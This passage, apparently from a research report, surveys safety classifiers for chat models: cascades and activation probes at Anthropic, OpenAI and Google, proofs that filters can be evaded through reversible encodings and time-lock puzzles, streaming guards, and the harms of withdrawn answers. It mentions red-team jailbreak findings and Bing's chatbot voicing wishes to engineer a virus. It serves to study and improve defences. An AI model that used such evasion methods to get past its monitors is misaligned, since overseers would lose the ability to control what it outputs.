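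To reduce compute, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front, which uses about a third as much compute and escalates roughly 10% of traffic. With c₁ at a third of c₂ and e at 10%, the formula above puts 77% of the total compute in the first stage. The final system saves more by using a probe there, which needs almost no compute, and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. By the same formula, average compute falls from 0.43 × c₂ to 0.055 × c₂, or to about an eighth. Both results match the paper's figures.

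Besides saving money, the probe was nearly as accurate as the larger separate classifier in tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two also tended to make different mistakes, probably because the probe works from activations and the separate classifier from text. The final system therefore keeps using the probe after escalation. It combines the two scores before converting them to probabilities, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the separate classifier.

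Paid testers attacked all four designs. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Per 1,000 queries | Computing, first system = 100% | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
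| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe-led cascade | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large, but a good part of it comes from a newer classifier model and better software. These cut the exchange classifier's compute to a third before the cascade reduced it further. Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

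The evidence on security is thinner because the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were as weak as the pair, testers would have found an average of 4.2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and a Poisson distribution gives a 21% chance of finding two or fewer. For the probe-led cascade, the expected number is 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none is 12%. Pooling the three systems that judge the request and the answer together gives stronger evidence. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against these systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the pair. A gap at least that large in this direction would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats every discovery as independent, and one skilled tester may well make several.

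The tests also differed. The researchers argue that changing the guarded model matters little, because their earlier work suggested that security depends mainly on the classifiers. For both cascades they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes probably made attacks easier to develop, so the table may understate the improvement. However, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and much effort. Testers found none for the probe-led cascade in about 1,700 hours.

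Anthropic reports that the final system cut the refusal rate by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the researchers' rebuilt version of the pair had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the drop from that is about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic alongside the live service, and it includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. The probe-led cascade also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

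### Two stages at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for a topic rather than an attack. In the system it published with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If it is, a language model called a safety reasoner works out which part of OpenAI's list of threats the answer falls under, and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For the two more capable versions, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers. When a probe's score suggests that harmful text is coming, the system stops showing the answer while a separate check runs, and resumes if the check finds nothing wrong.

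Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, so this first stage may well miss less. But it must also escalate a lot of harmless biology homework to the safety reasoner, which is slow. According to a 2025 OpenAI report cited in *Exstill*, the company sometimes ran its reasoner asynchronously, alongside the answer and without delaying it. A late result can still lead to action against an account, but it can't prevent the user from reading the text.

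OpenAI tested the whole system on deliberately difficult cases. In biology, it flagged 94.8% of the harmful ones, compared with 87.7% when checking only requests and 89.7% when checking only answers, so the two checks seem to catch partly different cases. In cybersecurity, it flagged 80.6%, compared with 74.9% for requests alone and 79.8% for answers alone, so checking requests as well as answers added less than one percentage point.

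The British government's AI Security Institute also attacked the system and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it heard about, but the institute expects to find more. Anthropic's testers needed 30 hours for their only success against the probe-led cascade. The two results are weak evidence about which company has the better design, because the tests differed. The institute's staff, unlike ordinary users, could read the safety reasoner's working and see the classifiers' labels as they attacked, and they sought a different kind of help from the model.

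OpenAI has largely kept this arrangement. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes additional safeguards for the more capable GPT-6 Astra, including monitoring that uses more context for users the company considers high-risk.

Google has put probes into its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied only input probes, so their cascade decides before the model has answered. It also escalates differently from Anthropic's. It lets through requests with very low scores and immediately flags those with very high scores. Only the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total, go to a language model. In their tests, this cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were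 wide.

Google's rule never rechecks a request with a very high score, even if the request is harmless. Anthropic's cascade sends every high-scoring request to the stronger classifier, which should prevent some mistaken refusals. Neither design rechecks a harmful request with a low score.

The Google team had the most trouble with long inputs. A probe that averages its scores over a whole text can miss a short harmful passage in a long document, and some more elaborate probes flagged too many harmless long texts. Judging a text by its highest-scoring parts instead of an average helped considerably, but it did little against attackers who kept adjusting their requests until one worked. The researchers cite other work suggesting that such attacks may be impossible to prevent.

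### Two proofs about what filters cannot do

Failures in testing might only mean that engineers need better classifiers. Two groups of researchers have argued that some failures are unavoidable.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge a text by its meaning. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible way that the user describes.
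- The user may know how to reverse the rewriting, and the filter cannot tell whether this is so.
- If a text is forbidden, any rewritten version that the reader can turn back into it is forbidden too.

Suppose the rules allow some text A and forbid some text B. Some reversible rewriting turns B into A, so the model might have produced A by rewriting B, and the user might be able to recover B. By the third assumption, A is then forbidden, which contradicts the supposition that it was allowed. The rules must therefore permit every text or none.

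The paper also discusses programs, which a model can receive or write. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general method for deciding from a program's text whether it has a given kind of behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses tools from cryptography. Its first theorem concerns prompt filters (input classifiers) that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there could be a model and a source of harmful requests that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues think the assumption about speed is realistic, because a company with a filter as powerful as the model could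 use the filter's technology in the model's place.

The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Locking a message in such a puzzle is quick, but recovering it takes a long series of calculations that extra computers don't shorten. Cryptographers generally believe these puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it. In the theorem, the model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not. Two further theorems cover slower filters if the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a published key that the attacker can use.

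Ball and colleagues' result on output filters applies where harm is hard to recognise from the text, as in a complicated business plan that would quietly shut out certain customers. They show that for any model there could be another with about the same running time, and a standard of harm under which its answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter could distinguish them from the original model's answers. Doing so would require breaking cryptography. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The filter in the theorem receives the request along with the answer, so the result also covers exchange classifiers. It doesn't cover harm that is easy to recognise. For example, a filter given the limit for paracetamol can flag "sixteen tablets a day".

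### Why a fixed index escapes

A search engine with a fixed index avoids both problems because its documents don't follow instructions. A user can ask Google for the NHS page on paracetamol, but no query can change the form of the page's advice, so Glukhov and colleagues' first assumption fails. Ball and colleagues' first theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires the model to work out the hidden request and act on it, which a system that only looks up documents never does. The speed limit also disappears, since the search engine can spend far longer judging a page than showing it.

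Retrieved documents can also carry hidden meanings. Someone can publish a page that contains one, and a search engine may index the page without detecting it. But the publisher has to write the page in advance, and it stays available for inspection afterwards.

Glukhov and colleagues mention a similar option for language models. A company could restrict a model to answers that staff have approved in advance, which would make it much like a search engine. They add that this would make the model much less useful. It also wouldn't stop a user from combining several approved answers into something harmful.

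### How far the proofs reach

Both results concern the worst case. In Glukhov and colleagues' proof, a text counts as forbidden if it might be a disguised version of something forbidden. By that standard, a company would have to block "Do not take more than eight tablets", because some user could have agreed on a secret meaning for it. A real classifier only has to estimate how likely a disguised meaning is. If the user's instructions are in the conversation, an exchange classifier can use them, unlike an output classifier. It may still fail to work out what they do, because with complicated instructions that can require carrying them out.

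Ball and colleagues prove that certain models exist, but they don't show that Claude or Gemini is one of them. They admit that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but point out that attacks once dismissed as artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That is a good reason to take the theorems seriously as warnings, but it can't be used to estimate how often a filter will fail in an ordinary chat service.

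The proofs also assume that disguising text doesn't make the model's answers worse, but it often makes them much worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and it normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that disguised the text, its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3%. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. An attacker who receives instructions of that quality for a dangerous experiment probably won't succeed.

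This protection may not last. The two attacks reduced model ability by very different amounts, which suggests that attackers can find ones that reduce it less, and more capable models will probably handle disguised text better. OpenAI's strongest automated attack on GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the attack and 83.6% without it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the attack involved disguise. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

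Ball and colleagues' theorems cover only filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't apply to probes. In their first theorem, a fast external filter fails because it can't do the long calculation that reveals the request. The guarded model does that calculation itself, and a probe can use the resulting activations with almost no extra computation. But nobody has proved that a simple probe could detect the harmful request in those activations, and Google's difficulty with persistent attackers suggests that probes also have serious limits.

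Only someone who runs the model can install a probe. A developer who buys API access to GPT-5.6 or Claude receives text but no activations. The developer can add a classifier such as OpenAI's moderation tool, but that is an external filter, the kind the theorems apply to.

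## Judging an answer while it is being written

Engineers who run a classifier on a chat service's answers must decide when it should judge them. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish two methods in *From Judgment to Interference*. In full detection, the classifier judges the answer once, after it is complete. In partial detection, it judges each prefix (the part of the answer written so far) and can stop the model midway.

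This choice doesn't arise with search results, because each page was complete when the crawler downloaded it, and a classifier could read all of it before any user saw it. Even a news page that changes every few minutes reaches the index as a series of complete copies.

A chat service that uses full detection can hold the answer back until the classifier has finished. At 50 tokens a second, the user waits 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer. The service can instead stream the answer and withdraw it if it is flagged, but by then the user may have read it all. Partial detection avoids the long wait, but the classifier has to judge an unfinished answer.

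A classifier built for complete texts can wrongly flag many more harmless answers when it is run on every prefix. Li and colleagues tested classifiers that they had trained on complete answers. The largest, with seven billion parameters, correctly passed 93% of harmless answers when it read them whole, but only 63% when it judged them prefix by prefix. This approach can also require much more computation. A classifier that rereads the whole prefix every 32 tokens processes about 16,900 tokens for a 1,000-token answer, while classifiers designed for streaming keep their earlier calculations and process each token once.

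### What label should a harmless opening carry?

Engineers train classifiers on labelled examples, and a label usually applies to a whole answer. Suppose two answers begin "The maximum dose for an adult is". One continues with "eight tablets in 24 hours" and is labelled 0, for harmless. The other continues with "sixteen tablets in 24 hours" and is labelled 1, for harmful. If every prefix inherits the label of its answer, the training data contains the same seven harmless words labelled once as 0 and once as 1.

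Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. If a share q of the answers with this opening turn out harmful, and the classifier gives the opening a probability p of harm, the average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals q. Here q is 0.5, so the classifier learns to score a harmless opening at 50%. That score is too high even as a forecast, because on a live service far fewer than half of the answers with this opening will give a dangerous dose.

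### A loss that mostly ignores the opening

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic kept the labels for whole exchanges and changed how training penalises their probe. From the activations at token t, the probe computes a raw score z(t), which is positive if harm is more likely than not. The researchers first smooth these scores by averaging the last M of them:

s(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − M + 1)] / M

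They set M to 16, so a single odd token has only a sixteenth of the influence on the result. They then add up the penalties for all the tokens from M to the last token, T, but give each one a different weight:

loss = a(M) × penalty(M) + … + a(T) × penalty(T)

a(t) = exp(s(t)/τ) / [exp(s(M)/τ) + … + exp(s(T)/τ)]

Here penalty(t) is the cross-entropy at token t, measured against the label of the whole exchange. The weights sum to 1, and the tokens with the highest harm scores get nearly all the weight. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss favours those tokens.

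For example, suppose an answer has only three positions, with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 4. The probe has scored the first two positions as harmless and the last as harmful.

| Label of the whole answer | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.35 | 4.02 |

If the answer is harmful, the probe has done what it should. Equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the two low scores at the start, while Anthropic's weights hardly penalise it. If the answer is harmless, the last score is a false alarm, and Anthropic's weights penalise it about three times as heavily as equal weights would. This suits streaming, where one flag can stop the rest of the answer. Anthropic's weights also penalise a probe that scores a harmful answer as harmless throughout. With −4 at all three positions, the weights are equal and the loss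 is 4.02.

On live traffic, the probe uses a slightly different average. It multiplies the old average by a fixed fraction and the new score by one minus that fraction, then adds the two, so it needs to store only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe on a stored set of attacks. It did best with both, when about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, so this figure doesn't show how much harmful text a user could have read before the flag.

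### Marking where the harm begins

Another solution is to give each token its own label. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 requests and answers, to do this. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. The researchers had tried two other methods of finding harmful words, but neither gave reasonable results when they checked by hand.

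Their guard (a classifier that protects a language model) is called the Streaming Content Monitor. It learns from both the word labels and the whole-answer labels, so its score for a token also reflects how the answer is likely to turn out. It stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens. Raising k increased the share of flags that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. The researchers suggest a low k for children's services and a higher one for customer service.

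FineHarm's labels are crude. In the sentence "Take sixteen tablets", they would mark both "take" and "tablets" as harmful, although the danger comes from the number.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) describes a more careful procedure for finding where the harm in an answer begins. Several language models write continuations of each prefix of a harmful answer, and a classifier judges the completed answers. If it finds at least 85% of them unsafe or "controversial" (the team's label for text whose harmfulness depends on context), a large language model then judges whether the prefix alone is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next. The first token at which the prefix meets both conditions marks the start of the harm, and every later token gets the same label.

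Judging a partial answer only by its possible continuations would exaggerate the danger, because some models continue almost any opening harmfully if the request asks for harm. Even the word "The" could then count as the place where the harm begins.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming guard trained on these labels, flags an answer only after classifying two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. The team tested its timing on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. In nearly 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell inside that sentence. But the marked sentence is the first sentence of the answer in 91% of cases (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026, *Predict, Don't React*), so a guard that stopped every answer in its first sentence would have scored higher.

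### Forecasting the rest of the answer

Kavumba and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with a forecast. Their guard, StreamGuard, estimates this value for each prefix:

V(request, prefix) = average harm of the likely complete answers that begin with this prefix

To create training targets, four language models each write four continuations of a prefix, and a classifier scores the 16 completed answers between 0 and 1. The target is the average score, so if 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate. When the true value is 0.5 and every score is 0 or 1, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or 0.125.

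Forecasting gives the paracetamol opening a low target because most models would continue it with the right dose. The target is low even if the answer in the training data went on to recommend sixteen tablets. "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high target, although it contains no instructions yet. A guard that detects where harm begins may still let those words through.

### Holding back one sentence

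A single token often carries too little meaning to judge, and waiting for the complete answer is too late. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges the answer after each sentence. The model writes a sentence into a hidden buffer. While it writes the next one, the guard judges the answer so far, and the service shows the finished sentence only if the guard clears it.

The guard's training data, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 full and partial conversations. For harmful answers, more of the partial versions come from around the first harmful sentence, so that the guard could learn to recognise when an answer turns harmful. On one benchmark, a guard trained only on complete answers caught 61% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 89% for the guard trained on both complete and partial answers.

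The cost of the buffer is easy to calculate. If sentences have s tokens, the model writes v tokens a second and one check takes g seconds, then

extra delay before the first text = s/v + g

At 50 tokens a second, a model writes a 20-token sentence in 0.4 seconds (s/v). Yu and colleagues' guard took 36 milliseconds per check on average, so writing and checking the first sentence takes about 0.44 seconds. After that, the guard adds delay only if a check takes longer than the model takes to write the next sentence.

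The researchers also simulated how much checking would delay the end of an average answer, which had 160 tokens in 16 short pieces. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. Checking while the model kept writing added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, and 102.5 milliseconds at 320.

A delay of less than half a second is short compared with the 20 seconds that full detection can take. However, the buffer protects the reader only if the harm becomes clear within one sentence. If the first two sentences are instructions for a crime but only the third makes that clear, the user will already have read them.

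### Reading the activations as the model writes

A probe like Anthropic's avoids most of the computation that a separate guard requires. *Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) describes probes that check each token in under a millisecond. A probe on a single middle layer reproduced most of a strong guard's decisions, though its designers prioritized speed over accuracy.

Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) is a more elaborate probe. It is trained on labels for segments of text instead of tokens, and the training penalty applies only near the end of each segment, after the probe has processed most of it. Some versions keep running averages over shorter and longer stretches of the answer, so they can combine evidence from different sentences. PGuard slowed a 122-billion-parameter model by 0.82% to 2.26%.

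Activations may also contain information about text that the model hasn't written yet. *AERIC* (2026) describes a probe that checks whether the activations are moving away from those of safe answers to the same kind of request. The probe ranked harmful answers above harmless ones more reliably than the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs no token labels. It uses a guard built for complete texts and reads the guard's activations while the guard processes the answer. A sparse autoencoder breaks these activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method keeps the features that differ most between safe and unsafe texts, typically 32 of them, and adds up their weighted strengths at each token. It also worked on an ordinary language model not trained as a guard.

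The table compares the main guards using F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a guard catches most harmful texts and most of its flags are correct.

| Guard | Training data | F1 on answers | How early it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion parameters | 29,000 exchanges with word labels | 97.2 | After 18% of the answer on average |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | Token labels from simulated continuations and a judge | 80.4 | By the end of the first harmful sentence in 89.9% of cases |
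| StreamGuard, 8 billion | Forecasts from 16 continuations per prefix | 81.9 | By the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases |
| SentGuard, 4 billion | 62,000 full and partial conversations | 88.7 (complete answers) | Within two sentences in 90.5% of cases |
| NExT-Guard, 8 billion | Labels for whole exchanges | 84.3 | Close to the first harmful token |

Only the figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard come from the same tests, so the table is not a ranking. Li and colleagues tested their monitor on held-out FineHarm data, which has the same kind of labels as the training data. When Fang and colleagues ran the monitor on three other collections of answers, its average F1 was only 74.5.

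StreamGuard has a small but fairly consistent lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream at this size. It missed 4.9% of the 813 harmful answers, while Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%, and the two wrongly flagged about the same share of difficult harmless answers (4.5% and 4.6%). Some of StreamGuard's lead in F1 may come from its training data, since Kavumba and colleagues trained it on the training sections of several of the benchmarks they used.

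On the same five benchmarks, SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless answers at some point while they were being written, and Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged about 9.3%. Both rates would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but the benchmarks contain an unusual amount of sensitive material.

### Guards that react to single words

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a streaming guard may stop at the word "overdose" even in a text about preventing one. In tests on GPT-4o's answers to sensitive but harmless requests, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly stopped 28% of the answers on average. A guard of the same size and family that read the complete exchange wrongly flagged 17%. Many of these errors therefore seem to come from the small model's general caution, and perhaps 11 percentage points from judging the text too soon. The eight-billion-parameter streaming guard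 wrongly stopped 11% of the answers.

Fang and colleagues argue that training guards on token labels teaches them to react to isolated keywords instead of following the context. They had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor from Li and colleagues both tended to stop before that token, while NExT-Guard stopped closer to it.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because all 300 answers did become harmful. A guard that stopped early may have overreacted to a word, or it may have correctly predicted the harm. Wang and colleagues' results support the criticism better, because their answers stayed harmless to the end.

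Wang and colleagues reduce wrongful stops by adding a second check. When the streaming guard flags a token, a further-trained version of the same model predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole text and gives its own verdict. The service stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". This cut wrongful stops from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. But the model keeps writing during the second check, so the user may see more harmful text unless the service holds it back.

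### A thousand chances of a false alarm

Partial detection also gives a guard many more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and one flag stops the answer. If the errors were independent, the chance of wrongly stopping a harmless 1,000-token answer would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

A service that produced a million such answers a day would wrongly stop about 95,000 of them. To lower that share to 0.1%, the guard could make only about one error per million tokens.

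In practice, errors on neighboring tokens are correlated. The prefix that ends at token 501 contains the prefix that ends at token 500, so a guard will usually give the two very similar scores. If it misclassifies a paragraph about preventing overdoses, it will probably flag many tokens in a row. Suppose its false flags always come in runs of 20. The average is still one false flag per 10,000 tokens, but there is only one run in every 200 answers, so the guard wrongly stops about 0.5% of them. If it flagged either every token in an answer or none, it would wrongly stop 0.01%. It is therefore hard to estimate from the per-token error rate how many answers a guard will wrongly stop.

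Smoothing removes many isolated errors. Suppose one token has a raw score of 8 and the 15 before it have scores of −4. Without smoothing, the probe would give a 99.97% probability of harm. Smoothing averages the 16 scores to −3.25, which corresponds to 3.7%. Qwen's rule of two tokens in a row also filters out isolated errors. If errors were independent, the rule would reduce the 9.5% to about 0.001%, but it helps much less when false flags come in runs.

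Smoothing does little when a guard misclassifies a whole passage, because the average of 16 high scores is also high. It also delays correct flags. If harmful text raises the raw scores from −4 to 4, a 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach zero, or 0.16 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Li and colleagues' rule doesn't require the k flagged tokens to be close together, so a long harmless answer can reach the limit through scattered errors.

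Counting conversations instead of tokens is a safer way to set the threshold. For their tests, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which a classifier refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. This accounts for all the repeated checks, whether or not their errors are related. The refusal rate could still rise on a service whose answers are much longer than those in WildChat.

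### Is a forecast of harm a fair reason to stop?

A guard that forecasts violations can stop an answer that has broken no rule so far. The user then loses harmless text because of a sentence the model might never have written.

The main argument for predicting harm from a partial answer is that a guard that waits for harmful text lets the model write some of it, and without a buffer the user may read it. The request also matters, because "first you must" is harmless in itself but worrying after someone has asked for bomb-making instructions. Engineers can test these predictions more directly than most predictions about people. They can let the model finish a sample of stopped answers out of the user's sight and count how many turn harmful. If the guard is well calibrated, about 80% of the partial answers it scores at 0.8 should turn harmful.

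A forecast can also be wrong because it is based on a different model from the one being guarded. StreamGuard learned from continuations by Llama and Qwen models, but the model it guards may behave quite differently. A well-trained chat model might continue the bomb sentence with "understand that I can't help with this". When Kavumba and colleagues used only a small Llama model to write the continuations, the guard stopped 93.8% of harmful answers in time, compared with 85.9% when they used only a small Qwen model. The choice of model thus changed how dangerous the same openings appeared.

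Probes avoid this problem because they read the activations of the model writing the answer. However, *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used probes to forecast a model's behaviour from the request alone and found that longer outputs were harder to predict. A forecast about a long answer, made from its first sentence, is therefore less trustworthy than a forecast about the next few words.

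Much also depends on how a service weighs the two kinds of mistake. Let H be the cost of showing a harmful answer and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. If the only choice is between stopping now and letting the whole answer through, stopping has the lower expected cost when

V > C / (C + H)

If letting a harmful answer through is 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, the service should stop any answer whose forecast probability of harm is above 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 out of 100 stopped answers would have been harmless. That might be acceptable for questions about bomb-making, but it would be hard to justify to people who ask about a safe dose of paracetamol. Kavumba and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off when they trained their guard on the worst of the 16 continuations instead of the average. The guard stopped 95.1% of harmful answers in time instead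 of 92.6%, but wrongly flagged 6.8% of difficult harmless answers instead of 4.5%.

A service that buffers its output can also wait. The model can write the next sentence where the user can't see it, and the guard can then judge that text instead of relying on a prediction. When the predicted risk is high, the service should therefore usually hold text back and run a stronger check rather than end the answer. Ending the answer on a prediction can be justified when harm builds up over many sentences, none of which would be flagged alone, because by the time the guard has clear proof, the user may already have most of the instructions.

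## Harm from unfinished and withdrawn answers

A filter that stops an answer midway leaves the user with part of a text. Four different things can then go wrong:

- The user reads harmful text before the filter stops it.
- The filter stops the answer before a warning that would have made it safe.
- The service shows an answer and then deletes it.
- The filter cuts off a person in distress in the middle of a conversation.

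Holding text back until a classifier has checked it mostly prevents harmful text from reaching the screen and having to be deleted. It doesn't restore a missing warning or help someone who needed the conversation to continue.

### Showing text before checking it

Cloud companies that sell access to language models usually let developers choose when the filter runs. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes for OpenAI's models on its Azure service. In the default mode, Azure collects the answer in chunks, checks each chunk and sends it on only if it passes. In asynchronous mode, Azure sends the text to the developer's application as the model produces it, while the filter runs in the background.

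Azure's filter sends separate messages giving the position of the last character it has fully checked. If it finds a violation, Azure stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the signal that it has found a violation will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter flags 991 characters that Azure has already sent.

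In English, 1,000 characters is roughly 170 words or 250 tokens, which a model writes in five seconds at 50 tokens a second. Many answers about paracetamol are shorter than 1,000 characters, so one that recommended sixteen tablets could appear in full before any flag arrived.

Azure can't retract text that has already reached the developer's application. Microsoft tells developers to write their own code to remove that text from the screen when a flag arrives late. If they don't, the flagged text stays on the user's screen and no more text follows.

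Amazon's Bedrock service offers the same choice. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, asynchronous mode blocks all later chunks once the filter finds inappropriate content, but the page gives no limit on how late the filter may find it. This mode also can't mask sensitive information, presumably because masking has to happen before the text is sent. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, or about eight words, between checks. Azure's 1,000 characters limit how late a flag may come rather than how often the filter runs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

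Microsoft (2023) restricted asynchronous filtering to approved customers because harmful text might get through, but any Azure customer can now turn it on. Some developers seem to do so only for speed. AI SDK's troubleshooting guide *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* lists asynchronous filtering as a solution users have reported when text arrives slowly and in big chunks.

### The missing liver warning

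Suppose a model is writing this answer: "An adult can take up to eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. An overdose can damage the liver, so ask a doctor first if you have liver disease." A filter detects the word "overdose" and stops the answer there. The reader sees the correct general limit but not the advice to ask a doctor first if they have liver disease. Most readers don't need that advice, but a reader with liver disease would have been safer without the filter.

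Warnings are especially prone to this mistake because they have to mention the danger and often come last. Checking text before showing it doesn't solve the problem, because if the first sentence passes and the second doesn't, the service shows the dose and blocks the warning. Asynchronous mode could even work better here, since the whole answer might appear before the filter flags it, as long as the application didn't then delete it.

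The usual error rates for streaming guards don't measure this harm. Wang and colleagues counted the harmless answers that guards wrongly stopped, but an answer that lost its liver warning would have counted the same as one that lost a friendly closing line. We can't tell from such figures how many warnings were lost or whether anyone took a dangerous dose as a result.

Engineers can reduce the risk by training or instructing the model to put the warning before the dose. If the answer then stops after the first sentence, the reader is left with "Ask a doctor first if you have liver disease", which is incomplete but safe. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial answer so that users don't mistake it for a complete one. It also describes the option of having another model continue from the text already shown, and that model might supply the warning.

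### Bing Chat and DeepSeek

*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) describes a long conversation that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had in February 2023 with the chatbot Microsoft had built into Bing. In a passage that Townhall quoted, the chatbot wrote that if it could do anything, it would want to engineer a deadly virus or persuade an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. A generic error message then replaced what it had written. Roose thought that Microsoft's safety filter had deleted the message. The deletion achieved little, because Roose had already read the message and later published what it contained.

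Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot later in 2023, and Roose's account can't show how Copilot behaves today. But in its current developer documentation, Microsoft still treats the brief appearance of harmful text as normal in asynchronous mode.

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular worldwide in January 2025, and users soon saw it delete its own answers. Fortune (2025) reported that when someone asked about the history of Tiananmen Square, DeepSeek began to describe the massacre there, then replaced the text with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." It did the same with questions about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

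NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time* found that DeepSeek might withdraw its answer to a question one time and answer the same question immediately another time. The censorship appeared in DeepSeek's own app and website, and Fortune found it far less consistent in smaller versions that people ran elsewhere. This suggests that at least some of it came from a separate filter, as with the names that ChatGPT refused to write.

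DeepSeek continued to withdraw answers after the first reports. MRC Free Speech America's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025), from a conservative American advocacy group, includes an August 2025 screen recording in which DeepSeek gives a long account of a Chinese protest over a school bullying case, then replaces it with the same two sentences. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test on 17 November 2026 in which researchers asked nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China. On two occasions, text appeared and then vanished. DeepSeek was among the models tested, so it was probably still withdrawing answers then.

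Bing's filter removed a violent fantasy, while DeepSeek's removed accounts of real events. In both cases, the user saw some text and then a stock message that didn't explain what was wrong with it. If an answer that wrongly recommended sixteen tablets were removed this way, a reader who remembered the number would have no reason to distrust it. A service that withdraws a false statement therefore also needs to correct it.

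Withdrawing an answer also removes the evidence a user needs to complain about a false accusation or censorship, unless they took a screenshot or recording in the few seconds before the text disappeared. There appears to be no user study of withdrawn answers, so it is unclear how much people remember of them or what they conclude from the deletion.

### Cutting off a person in distress

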